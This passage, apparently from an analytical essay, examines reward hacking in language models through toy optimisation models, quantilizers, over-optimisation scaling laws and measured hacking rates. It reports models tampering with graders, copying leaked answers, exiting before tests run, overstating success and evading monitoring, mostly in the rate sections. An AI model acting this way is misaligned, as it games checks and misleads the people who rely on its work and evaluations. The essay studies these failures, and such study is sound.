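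The measurements also cover only the proxy score, so they can't show whether the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is. Other researchers had already found that optimising against small reward models for long enough lowers true quality, which independent light-tailed errors would not cause.

Newer studies can examine this dependence because they compare scores with known correct answers. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The example with standard deviations of 1 and 2 had the same pattern, and its extreme scores came mostly from wrong answers. Yano and colleagues suggest that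 this larger variance may be evidence that reward hacking is frequent. But it can also come from wrong answers with very low scores, which an optimiser would never select, so the variance is weaker evidence than the top scores themselves.

Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the top-scoring eighth of answers with the accuracy of all answers, using 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth were at least as accurate as the average answer. The other six were all on the same code-generation task. In three of these, the highest-scoring of the 32 programs was correct less often than one chosen at random, by 8, 17 and 17 percentage points, so selecting the top score did net harm in about 5% of the combinations tested. The experiment could not measure the effect of errors too rare to show up among 32 answers.

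One of those three was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family as the one whose scores had looked roughly normal to Kwa and colleagues. More generally, Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores, measured without checking which answers were correct, predicted no better than chance where limiting the selection would help. The accuracy of the top-scoring answers predicted this very well, as did the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

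## How much optimisation does it take to find a hack?

The best reason for reading the existence theorems as predictions is that training searches for high proxy reward rather than choosing policies at random. Bad behaviour that the proxy greatly overrates has a high proxy reward, so the search leads towards it, however rare it is. Similarly, random typing may never crash a program that an attacker could crash in an afternoon. On this view, the optimiser will find a hack if one exists.

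In defining catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues point out that the usual worry about misaligned AI is not an agent that pursues the opposite of what people want. The optimiser selects policies by proxy score alone, so reaching the highest score harms the designer only if a bad policy has that score. The argument therefore requires that some hack scores higher on the proxy than the good policies and that the optimiser reaches it, and the existence theorems don't establish either.

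### An agent that always reaches the maximum

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn the argument into a theorem by assuming an agent that knows its environment and picks exactly the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and they are also independent of what the agent can bring about. Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward is below a threshold $v$. Let $b$ be a value slightly above what an agent achieves by maximising a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. Finally, suppose that for any particular outcome, the best chance of bringing it about is at most $a$ on average over environments. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must then carry at least

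$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v \log_2\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. With $v = 0.5$, $b = 0.01$ and $a$ equal to one in a million, this is 2.3 million bits, or at least 2.3 million yes-or-no judgements. The number is large because the designer doesn't know which few outcomes will be within the agent's reach, and must describe enough good ones to cover the possibilities.

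This is a claim about average performance, so it is much closer to a forecast than Theorem 1 is. But it assumes independent rewards, so knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells that share a reward, so that $a$ becomes the chance of reaching a cell. They argue that $a$ could remain just as small, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none. But if a cell contains a million outcomes, and the agent can reach each one with an independent chance of one in a million, it can reach the cell 63% of the time, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to 3.7.

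The same paper proves that weaker optimisation can help this agent. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that carries that much and an optimisation strength at which optimising the proxy beats the best policy that uses no information. This holds if the policies tied for best on average sometimes differ in true return. Marklund and colleagues call the result Goldilocks' Law.

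### One answer in a million

A toy model shows how much optimisation it takes to find a rare hack. Suppose one possible answer to a prompt is worthless but has the highest proxy score, and the reference policy gives it with probability $p = 10^{-6}$. The ordinary answers all have different proxy scores, but they differ by far less than $\Delta$, the hack's lead over them.

Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It picks the hack whenever the hack is among the $n$ answers, which has probability $1-(1-p)^n$. This reaches one half at

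$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.693}{10^{-6}} = 693{,}000.$$

To find the KL divergence, rank all possible answers by proxy score and let $u$ be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. Under the reference policy $u$ is uniform, while the best of $n$ answers has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the winning answer,

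$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For 693,000 samples this is $13.4 - 1 = 12.4$ nats.

Exponential reweighting is the exact solution to training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, as Zhang and colleagues note for the equivalent problem with a KL budget. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{U/\beta}$, where $U$ is the proxy score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The optimisation strength is $1/\beta$. The odds of the hack become

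$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

and they are even when $\Delta/\beta = \ln 999{,}999 \approx 13.8$. The change is abrupt. The hack has a probability of 1% when strength times advantage is 9.2, and 99% when it is 18.4.

A KL budget limits the hack whatever the optimiser does. Suppose that a policy gives the hack with probability $x$. Sorting answers into "hack" and "everything else" cannot increase the divergence, so the policy's divergence from the reference policy is at least

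$$x\ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}.$$

At $x = 0.41$ this is about 5 nats, so 5 nats of optimisation can raise the probability of the hack to at most about 41%. Exponential reweighting reaches that limit in this model, but best-of-$n$ selection falls far short of it.

| KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible probability of the hack | Samples for best-of-$n$ | Probability of the hack under best-of-$n$ |
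|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 6 | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 41% | 400 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 76% | 60,000 | 6% |
| 12.4 | 92% | 693,000 | 50% |

The two methods differ because best-of-$n$ selection uses only the order of the scores. About half of its 12.4 nats come from choosing between ordinary answers whose scores barely differ. A policy that changed only the hack's probability would need just 6.2 nats to produce the hack half the time.

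Exponential reweighting uses the size of the scores, so good answers that score almost as high as the hack can keep it rare until the optimisation is much stronger. Suppose that the hack scores 1, that 1% of answers are excellent and score 0.9, and that the rest score 0. At a strength of 20, the policy gives an excellent answer 99.9% of the time and the hack 0.07% of the time. The hack's probability reaches one half only at a strength of 92. The proxy would therefore work well for a designer who stopped near 20.

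A flaw in the proxy may, however, reward many answers at once. If 10,000 different answers each have a probability of one in a million and all exploit the same flaw, best-of-$n$ selection needs only 69 samples for a 50% chance of picking one of them. The attacker comparison is more convincing for broad flaws, such as a preference for longer answers, than for a single strange answer.

### Training has to sample the hack first

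Computing the reweighted policy for a large language model would require going through every possible answer, so nobody does it. Instead, the policy repeatedly samples answers, receives scores for them, and updates, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes. *Knapsack RL* (2025) writes the objective as an average over answers that the model itself generates, so an answer that never comes up in the samples has no score to reinforce it.

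Suppose training draws 100,000 answers to the prompt in the toy model, and the hack's probability stays at one in a million until it is first drawn. There is a 90% chance that training never draws the hack. But under the reweighting formula, with strength times advantage equal to 20, the hack's probability would be 99.8%.

Gradient training would be slow to find a rare hack even if it could average over all answers exactly. Suppose it adjusts one number, the log-odds of the hack, in proportion to the slope of the expected proxy reward. That slope is $\Delta\,x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the hack's current probability, so it is close to zero when the hack is rare. Raising the probability from one in a million to one half takes about 9,000 times as long as raising it from 1% to one half.

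Once the hack appears, reinforcement can quickly make it common. If its initial odds are one in a million and each appearance multiplies them by ten, the first appearance takes about a million samples on average, the second another 100,000 and the third another 10,000.

A hack's probability under the reference policy can also understate the danger. Suppose the hack consists of six unusual choices in a row, each of which the reference policy makes 10% of the time. If only the complete hack earns extra reward, it appears about once in a million samples. If each choice earns a little extra reward on its own, each appears about once in ten samples, and training can reinforce them separately. Training on other prompts may also teach the model a similar trick, since the same network handles all prompts. A forecast therefore has to account for the rewards for partial steps towards the hack.

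Real training also falls short of the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence and compares it with actual results on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-$n$ selection came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, remained well below it. So a theorem about the exact optimum may not describe a policy trained with either algorithm. This doesn't make trained policies safe, because a run that gains less reward for the same divergence may move further from the reference policy.

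### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) have a guarantee against the attacker. An ordinary maximiser picks the action with the highest proxy score. *When to Use Quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a $q$-quantilizer as an agent that instead picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, ranked by expected proxy value. The base distribution serves as the reference policy.

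The guarantee concerns costs that the proxy leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a program that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Let $c(y) \geq 0$ be the unknown cost of action $y$. A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before, so

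$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \leq \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,c(y),$$

where $\pi_q$ is the quantilizer's policy. Choosing from the top 10% raises the expected cost at most tenfold, and choosing from the top 1% raises it at most a hundredfold. This holds for every cost function, including one that an enemy designed after seeing the proxy.

In the toy model, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% gives the hack once in 10,000 answers. Its KL divergence is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could give the hack 38% of the time. Unlike a KL budget, a quantilizer limits how much more likely each individual answer can become. Best-of-$n$ selection has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely.

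Taylor also proved that quantilizers get the most proxy reward of any policy that keeps the expected cost within $1/q$ times the base level for every possible cost function. Such a policy can make no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so it gets the most proxy reward by raising the highest-scoring actions to that limit and dropping the rest, as a quantilizer does. The LessWrong discussion *explained simply quantilizers* concludes that quantilizing makes sense when a designer can easily specify a safe policy but knows nothing about the cost except that it is never negative.

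The safety of the result depends on the base distribution. If the hack does a billion units of harm, the base distribution already has an expected harm of 1,000, and the quantilizer may raise this to 100,000. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to use people's own behaviour as the base: a teacher may forget to mention some failures in the reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The guarantee also weakens quickly over a sequence of decisions. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately, using the top 10% each time, it may make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this, but requires a base distribution over them.

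### How many times can the true reward turn?

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) examine whether the true reward can recover once it starts to fall as the number of samples increases. Their theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", covers methods that select among a model's answers without changing the model. A single number $\theta$ sets the strength of the selection, such as $n$ in best-of-$n$.

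The theorem has three conditions. Increasing the strength must multiply the probability of an answer by a factor that rises strictly with its proxy score. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ must also be continuous and strictly increasing in the proxy score. The true reward, as a function of the proxy score, must be bounded and never negative. The stated conclusion is that the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

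Even as stated, the theorem doesn't make hacking inevitable for every imperfect proxy, despite its title. It allows four cases, in which the true reward always rises, always falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The paper calls the last case "reward grokking".

The conclusion is also too general. Best-of-$n$ selection meets the first two conditions, since its density is $nu^{n-1}$ and the derivative of the log-density is $1/n + \ln u$. Now suppose that the true reward is 1 for answers below the 90th percentile of proxy score and for those between the 99.9th and 99.999th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward is

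$$0.9^n + 0.99999^n - 0.999^n.$$

It falls from 0.90 with one sample to 0.05 with 45, rises to 0.95 with about 4,650, and then falls towards zero, so it has two turning points rather than one. The proof relies on a theorem by Karlin that limits how often an average can change sign as the distribution shifts. The theorem requires the averaged function to stay the same, but in this proof it changes with $\theta$.

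Karlin's theorem supports a narrower claim for best-of-$n$ selection. If the true reward has at most one peak as the proxy percentile rises, then the expected true reward has at most one peak as $n$ rises. The assumption is reasonable for a proxy that works well until its highest scores, but it needs checking. Without that check, a designer who has seen the true reward fall can't rule out a recovery, or a second fall after that.

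Khalaf and colleagues also propose telling the four cases apart by the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest proxy scores. The slope at the highest scores determines whether the expected true reward rises or falls when $n$ is very large, but the slope at the lowest scores can give the wrong prediction for small $n$. Suppose the true reward rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of proxy scores and then declines steadily to 0. The rule predicts that the expected true reward will rise at first, but going from one sample to two lowers it from 0.50 to 0.37.

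Their remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the strength at which the expected true reward stops rising. For best-of-$n$ selection, this means solving

$$\int_0^1 r_{\text{true}}(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

Suppose that the true reward equals the proxy percentile, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless. With $n$ samples, the expected true reward is then $\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}$. It rises from 0.49 with one sample to 0.81 with nine or ten, then falls. The paper counts any fall beyond the peak as hacking, but the expected true reward is below its one-sample value only from 69 samples onwards.

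HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-$n$ and best-of-Poisson. Soft best-of-$n$ chooses among the $n$ answers with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers, one plus a Poisson variable, and picks the one with the highest score. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of that of exponential reweighting with the same average proxy reward. Best-of-Poisson doesn't require a sum over all possible answers.

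Khalaf and colleagues tested the methods on 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy, except among the top-scoring answers, where it fell as the proxy rose. When these were the top 5% of answers, a well-chosen soft best-of-$n$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ from around 50 samples onward.

A more realistic experiment used proxies of 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences from a larger reward model whose scores served as the true reward. The proxies scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased, tuning the optimisation strength kept it at its peak.

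HedgeTune needs a sample of true rewards for calibration, which the designer might get from a stronger but more expensive judge. Like test data, this sample can contain no examples of a rare hack, and HedgeTune then can't account for the hack.

### Over-optimisation curves

The standard measurements of this rise and fall come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judges, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences. They then optimised against each proxy and watched the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain in gold score was close to

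$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{for best-of-}n, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight. The best-of-$n$ curve, chosen using data up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted results up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell more slowly.

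The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times as large and net harm begins. If the peak is at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, net harm begins at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples. For reinforcement learning, the KL divergence where net harm begins is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times that at the peak. If the curve holds, a designer who goes somewhat past the peak therefore still keeps some of the gain.

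Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection, both to raise the gold score and to make it fall, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation across methods. In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between proxy and gold scores were nearly equal. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner, which it should have done if a more capable optimiser were better at exploiting it. But they tested only two sizes, and they say that neither model was powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They expect that more capable systems might do so, in which case the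 curves might no longer hold.

Similar curves appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results with half the error that a quadratic curve gave.

More recent work asks how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. Given $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that no policy can gain more than

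$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2fM)\}},$$

where $f$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the others.

They tested the effect of the amount of preference data using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As the number of comparisons $M$ increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain in gold score rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless preferences, a line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and a line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the results hardly distinguish the two. Either way, the gain grows slowly with more data, since 500 times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

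Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like $\ln(fM)$, and warn that a larger one risks over-optimisation. Their theorem supports the warning less well than the recommendation, because the proxy in their construction is the expected true reward given the data. Raising that proxy can't lower the true reward on average, so a larger budget would be wasteful but harmless. Real proxies can systematically overrate some responses, and then even the recommended budget may offer little protection. With 300,000 comparisons and $f = 0.5$, the recommendation taken literally is 11.9 nats, enough for a policy to produce the one-in-a-million hack 89% of the time.

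## How often do trained language models hack their rewards?

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, published counts of reward hacking in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It counted behaviour such as tampering with the scoring code or finding an existing answer instead of solving the task. OpenAI's o3 hacked in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks, and in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks, or 3.9% of attempts overall. On one RE-Bench task, speeding up a training script, it hacked in every attempt. METR thought the rate might be higher on RE-Bench because most of those tasks let the model see how its work would be scored.

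Asking the model not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for MIRI, reproduces METR's hacking rates under four prompts. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", 70% when it asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

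### Three denominators

Each of these figures could appear in a headline as the rate at which o3 hacks. They differ mainly in what they are a share of. For a single model,

$$P(\text{hack}) = P(\text{task has an exploit}) \times P(\text{hack} \mid \text{task has an exploit}).$$

Suppose that 5% of tasks contain an exploit and that a model uses it in 60% of its attempts at those tasks. The model's hacking rate across all tasks is 3%, but a researcher who keeps only the exploitable tasks in order to study hacking will report 60%.

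Choosing tasks by looking for hacks raises the figure further. Suppose the model hacks half of the exploitable tasks in 20% of attempts and the other half in every attempt. A researcher who tries each task once and keeps those where the model hacked should expect to keep five always-hacked tasks for every one hacked 20% of the time, which gives a hacking rate of 87% on new attempts. Selecting tasks this way is fine for studying hacks or testing a remedy, but the resulting rate doesn't describe ordinary tasks.

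The share of training runs that produce a hacking model can differ from the share of answers that are hacks. Suppose that four of ten training runs produce models that hack in 90% of their answers, and the other six produce models that never hack. Then 36% of answers are hacks, and 40% of runs produced a hacking model. If all ten models hacked in 36% of their answers, the share of answers would be the same, but the share of runs would be 100% or 0%, depending on how often a model must hack to count as a hacking model. METR's 1,215 attempts with o3 all used the product of one training process, so they provide a good deal of evidence about o3 but very little about how often such training produces a model like it.

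*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, treats METR's cases as examples from particular tasks and software set-ups, not as estimates of how common reward hacking is. It also does not pool results with incompatible outcomes, and it seems right not to pool the rates below either.

### Rates in finished models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports two widely quoted exploit rates, 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In the benchmark, 13 models use a command line to do multi-step work, such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program. Each task has an honest solution and at least one shortcut. In one log-searching task, o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. An attempt counts as an exploit if its logs show any of six kinds of event, including tampering with the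 evaluation, faking an earlier step and reading leaked answers.

So even the 0.6% is a rate among tasks that offer an exploit. The presence of an exploit doesn't guarantee a high rate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
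| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The hard tasks offer the same exploits as the standard ones but take more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models hacked more often on the hard tasks. Thaman also made the exploits harder to use by hiding the grader's files, protecting its code and checking intermediate steps. Across all models, this cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%).

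V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Because all their later training differs, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges. But the result fits a pattern among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which those given more reinforcement learning for reasoning also hacked more.

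The exact rates are less reliable than the gap between them. Thaman describes 10 instances of each of four task families, plus 35 chains of linked tasks per model. Counting the six steps of each instance separately gives about 275 observations, so one exploit would be 0.36% and two would be 0.73%. A plain count can't produce 0.6%. Nor can it produce the 0.4% reported for V3 on data-pipeline tasks alone, where a single exploit would exceed 1%. These figures must come from some weighting or a larger sample. The low rates could also be underestimates. A manual check of 50 attempts that the detector had passed found no missed exploits, but that is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%.

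Rogero collects further rates from 2026, measured by METR, the coding-software company Cursor and the research organisation Transluce:

| Measured by | Model | What counted | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude Opus 4.6 | Trying to hack, for example by stealing the grading rubric | About 80% | Attempts on tasks in an early version of one benchmark, MirrorCode |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Retrieving a known fix instead of working one out | 63% | Successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark |
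| Transluce | Coding agents in real use | Severe cases of overstating success or evading monitoring | Nearly 2% | Transcripts of users' sessions |

Cursor's figure is a share of successes, which can be much larger than the share of attempts. If a model looks up the answer in 30 of 100 attempts, succeeding every time, and succeeds in a quarter of the other 70, it averages 47.5 successes, and 63% of them are look-ups. Cursor also relied on an AI auditor to judge 731 attempts. A company that wants bugs fixed might not mind if its model finds an existing fix, but a benchmark score is supposed to measure problem-solving, and it doesn't when the model looks up the answer.

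When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, cheating made it impossible to say how capable the model was. METR (2026) measures capability by a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts with cheating:

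| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It doesn't give a cheating rate and says only that the detected rate was higher than for any public model it had tested with the same software. But discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every attempt at them. As with o3, an average over the whole suite would hide this.

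### Rates across training runs

Measuring how often training produces hacking requires training models. Most studies that do this deliberately start with tasks with a known exploit.

Many of them follow the design of Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose coding environments from Claude's real training that they knew were vulnerable to hacks. They told the model about the hacks, either in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents that discussed them, and the model then learned to hack during reinforcement learning. They wanted to see what else a model learns along with hacking, so they needed it to hack reliably. Rogero reports that deception and sabotage of safety research increased drastically. The study therefore shows what happens once training rewards a known hack,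 but it doesn't measure what share of production environments contain one or how often an uninformed model would discover it.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a setting even more favourable to hacking. The researchers altered the tests for its 103 programming problems to be wrong, so a correct program fails them. The prompt contains hints about two ways to pass anyway: ending the program before the tests run, or recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. For comparison, the researchers use a version without the loopholes to train models that don't hack.

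In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) repeated both of Anthropic's settings with four openly available models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used a filtered set of hard problems and counted a hack only if a program contained one of three known tricks, passed the vulnerable tests and failed a stricter check. All four models learned to hack in both settings within 500 training steps. Prompts that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. Even if these four were a random sample of models, the exact 95% interval for the share of models that learn to hack would extend down to 40%, and that share would still be for hard problems with known exploits.

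Knowledge of an exploit greatly affected how often models hacked, even without further training. Hu and colleagues showed other models programs written by one of their hacking models, then gave them new problems. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 52% of its submissions after seeing three programs and in 85% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% throughout, although it is not a weaker programmer.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured hacking at successive stages of training, using a standard set of programming problems (HumanEval) that differed from the training tasks. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before training to 41% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after training on examples to 17% after reinforcement learning. The paper's rates cover only solutions that passed the visible tests, so like Cursor's figure they leave out failures.

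In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) report the largest collection of training runs. They trained two small models 325 times on programming problems, mostly with a loophole that let the model write its own tests. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. Onset varied widely, even between runs with identical settings. Hacking tended to start earlier when they sampled more answers per problem, as expected from the toy model of search, and when they put the easy problems first. But a higher rate of hacking before training did not always mean an earlier onset.

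Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the 325 runs reached onset. When a run never reached it, they recorded the last step of training instead. In one group of ten runs with a lower learning rate than usual, estimates from five runs predicted the other five with zero error, however the researchers split the ten. All ten runs probably ended without onset and so received the same value.

With the same model, problems and loophole, other settings clearly did lead to onset. The runs averaged about 230 steps, and those without onset might have begun hacking later. A rate among training runs therefore needs a stated training length, just as a rate among tasks needs a stated set of tasks. The order of the problems matters too. Onset came 97% later on average when the researchers used a simulator of the training process to choose the order than with the four ordinary orders they compared.

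### What the rates say about the theorems

Theorem 1 holds whether the measured rate is 0% or 100%. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacked in 0% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%, on the same standard tasks with the same scoring. Protecting the grader reduced hacking by 88%, but it almost certainly did not make the proxy exactly equivalent to what the designers want. The proxy would count as hackable under the theorem in all of these cases. The rates differ because of the model, its training and the ease of the exploit, none of which appears in the theorem.

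For the same reason, a high rate of reward hacking doesn't confirm the theorem, which has been proved and would be true even if no language model had ever hacked its reward. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the policies that a particular neural network can produce include an inversion, and observing a hack by that network can settle the question.

However, frequent hacking can support the claim that training typically finds hacks, even without the theorem. If researchers randomly sampled the environments that companies use, trained a model on each in the ordinary way and found hacking in most runs, they would establish the claim for those companies and methods. None of the studies above has this design. In the studies with many training runs, researchers chose the exploit in advance, and in those with more ordinary tasks, they examined models that were already trained.

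Most of them also count something other than a fall in true return. In the experiments with prompted hacks, Hu and colleagues found that the pass rate on the vulnerable tests rose while the pass rate on the strict check stayed near zero. By the strict check alone, the models did no worse than before, since it scores their earlier honest failures and their later hacks the same. A designer who prefers an honest failure to a fake success, as most probably do, would say that the true return fell.

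In Thaman's benchmark, R1-Zero solved 81.2% of tasks and V3 solved 77.8%, as judged by a hidden recomputation. This shows that the model that hacks more can also solve more of the tasks, but it doesn't measure the effect of training, because V3 was not R1-Zero's starting point. A hacking rate of 13.9% is thus compatible with a net benefit, or with net harm if a few of the hacks do enough damage.

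### Do the observed rates make the gap unimportant?

A practical reader may reply that the logic hardly matters any more. Models from several companies hack, some on most attempts at certain tasks, including outside experiments designed to produce hacking. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system during training, and the company noticed only when the system crashed. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic post reporting that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. Someone who expected hacking because of Theorem 1 was roughly right, although the theorem does not justify that expectation.

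This is mostly right as advice to an engineer. Anyone who trains a capable model for a long time on hard problems with an accessible grader should expect hacks and look for them. But that advice rests entirely on the measurements, so it applies only under similar conditions. o3 hacked its reward about 40 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST. An engineer whose tasks resemble HCAST would greatly overestimate the rate of hacking by relying on the RE-Bench figure, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between the two.

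The gap also affects what people do about hacking. Fairly simple protections for the grader removed most of the hacking that Thaman detected, and changing the order of the training problems nearly doubled how long Deng and colleagues could train before hacking took over. If an inversion were enough to make hacking typical, protecting the grader would have little point, because almost any repaired proxy still has inversions.

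The gap matters most for models that don't exist yet, because their hacking can't be measured. Evidence on whether more capable models hack more is mixed. Rogero reports that Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark with tests that no honest solution can pass, also showed more hacking in more capable models, except among Claude models. SpecBench, which tests agents on long programming tasks, showed less hacking overall in more capable models. An existence theorem is compatible with all of these trends, so it can't be used to choose between them.
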